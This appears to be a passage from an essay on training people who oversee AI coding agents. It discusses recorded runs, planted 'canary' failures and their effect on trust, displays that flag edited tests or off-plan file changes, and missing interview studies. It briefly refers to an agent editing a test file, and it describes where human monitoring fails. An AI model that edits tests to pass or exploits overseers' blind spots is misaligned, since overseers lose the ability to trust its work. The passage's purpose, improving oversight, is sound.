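Trainers who work with AI agents could use recorded runs with known outcomes instead of relying on experts' opinions alone. In one version of ShadowBox, trainees watch a video, click when they notice a relevant cue, and compare the time and place of their clicks with experts' clicks. A developer could watch a recorded run in the same way, stop it when she became concerned, and then find out how it ended. The trainers should include plenty of runs without failures, or she will learn to expect a failure every time, as the pilots may have done in Olson and Sarter's simulator.

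### Planting failures for practice

Another way to give overseers practice is to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command also used a planted failure. But Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether planted errors make overseers better at catching real ones.

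Bainbridge thought artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An organisation could reduce this risk by revealing each planted failure soon afterwards and reporting real and planted failures separately.

Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 really fail and the organisation plants failures in another 200, with the cue as common in planted failures as in real ones. The overseer now sees the cue in 168 failing runs instead of 8, so she gets 21 times as much practice. About 26% of the runs with the cue now contain a failure, which gives her a reason to keep checking them, but only about 1.2% contain a real one. If she is not told which failures were planted, she will greatly overestimate the risk in ordinary work.

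### Displays that make a cue easier to notice

A display that shows expected behavior beside actual behavior can reduce the skill an overseer needs. Bainbridge recommended this for factory controls. She also warned that automation can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 did after an engine failed, so she wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

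For a coding agent, a display could list changed files that the agreed plan did not mention, highlight edited tests, and show how long similar tasks usually take. Someone who knew less about the task than the developer in the opening example could then have noticed the test file too.

Bainbridge also saw the limits of this approach. People will not keep watching a display if the system almost never fails. A computer that can calculate the target values can also compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Comparing an agent's work with its plan also doesn't help if the plan is wrong. Even a good display may do little to improve accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with web users.

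Controls can also help people learn which cues to trust. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready, so she leaves the old pump running to see whether the warning was right. An overseer who stops every doubtful run never finds out which of her doubts were justified. Letting some of those runs continue on an isolated copy of the project would give her, at little risk, the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

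### The interviews that are still missing

Designers of training and displays need to know which cues experienced overseers use, but no one appears to have published a study using CDM interviews with people who oversee AI agents.

Park and colleagues came fairly close to a CDM interview. They watched developers think aloud while working on their own tasks, then asked them to divide their supervision into stages and draw diagrams of it. This is similar to other kinds of cognitive task analysis, but the developers were describing the task they had just done, which might not have included a difficult moment. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, in interviews of about an hour each. Neither study took people back through one difficult incident several times, as a CDM interview does.

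*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) cites the original paper on CDM but aims to turn the experience and tacit knowledge of master practitioners into material for AI agents.
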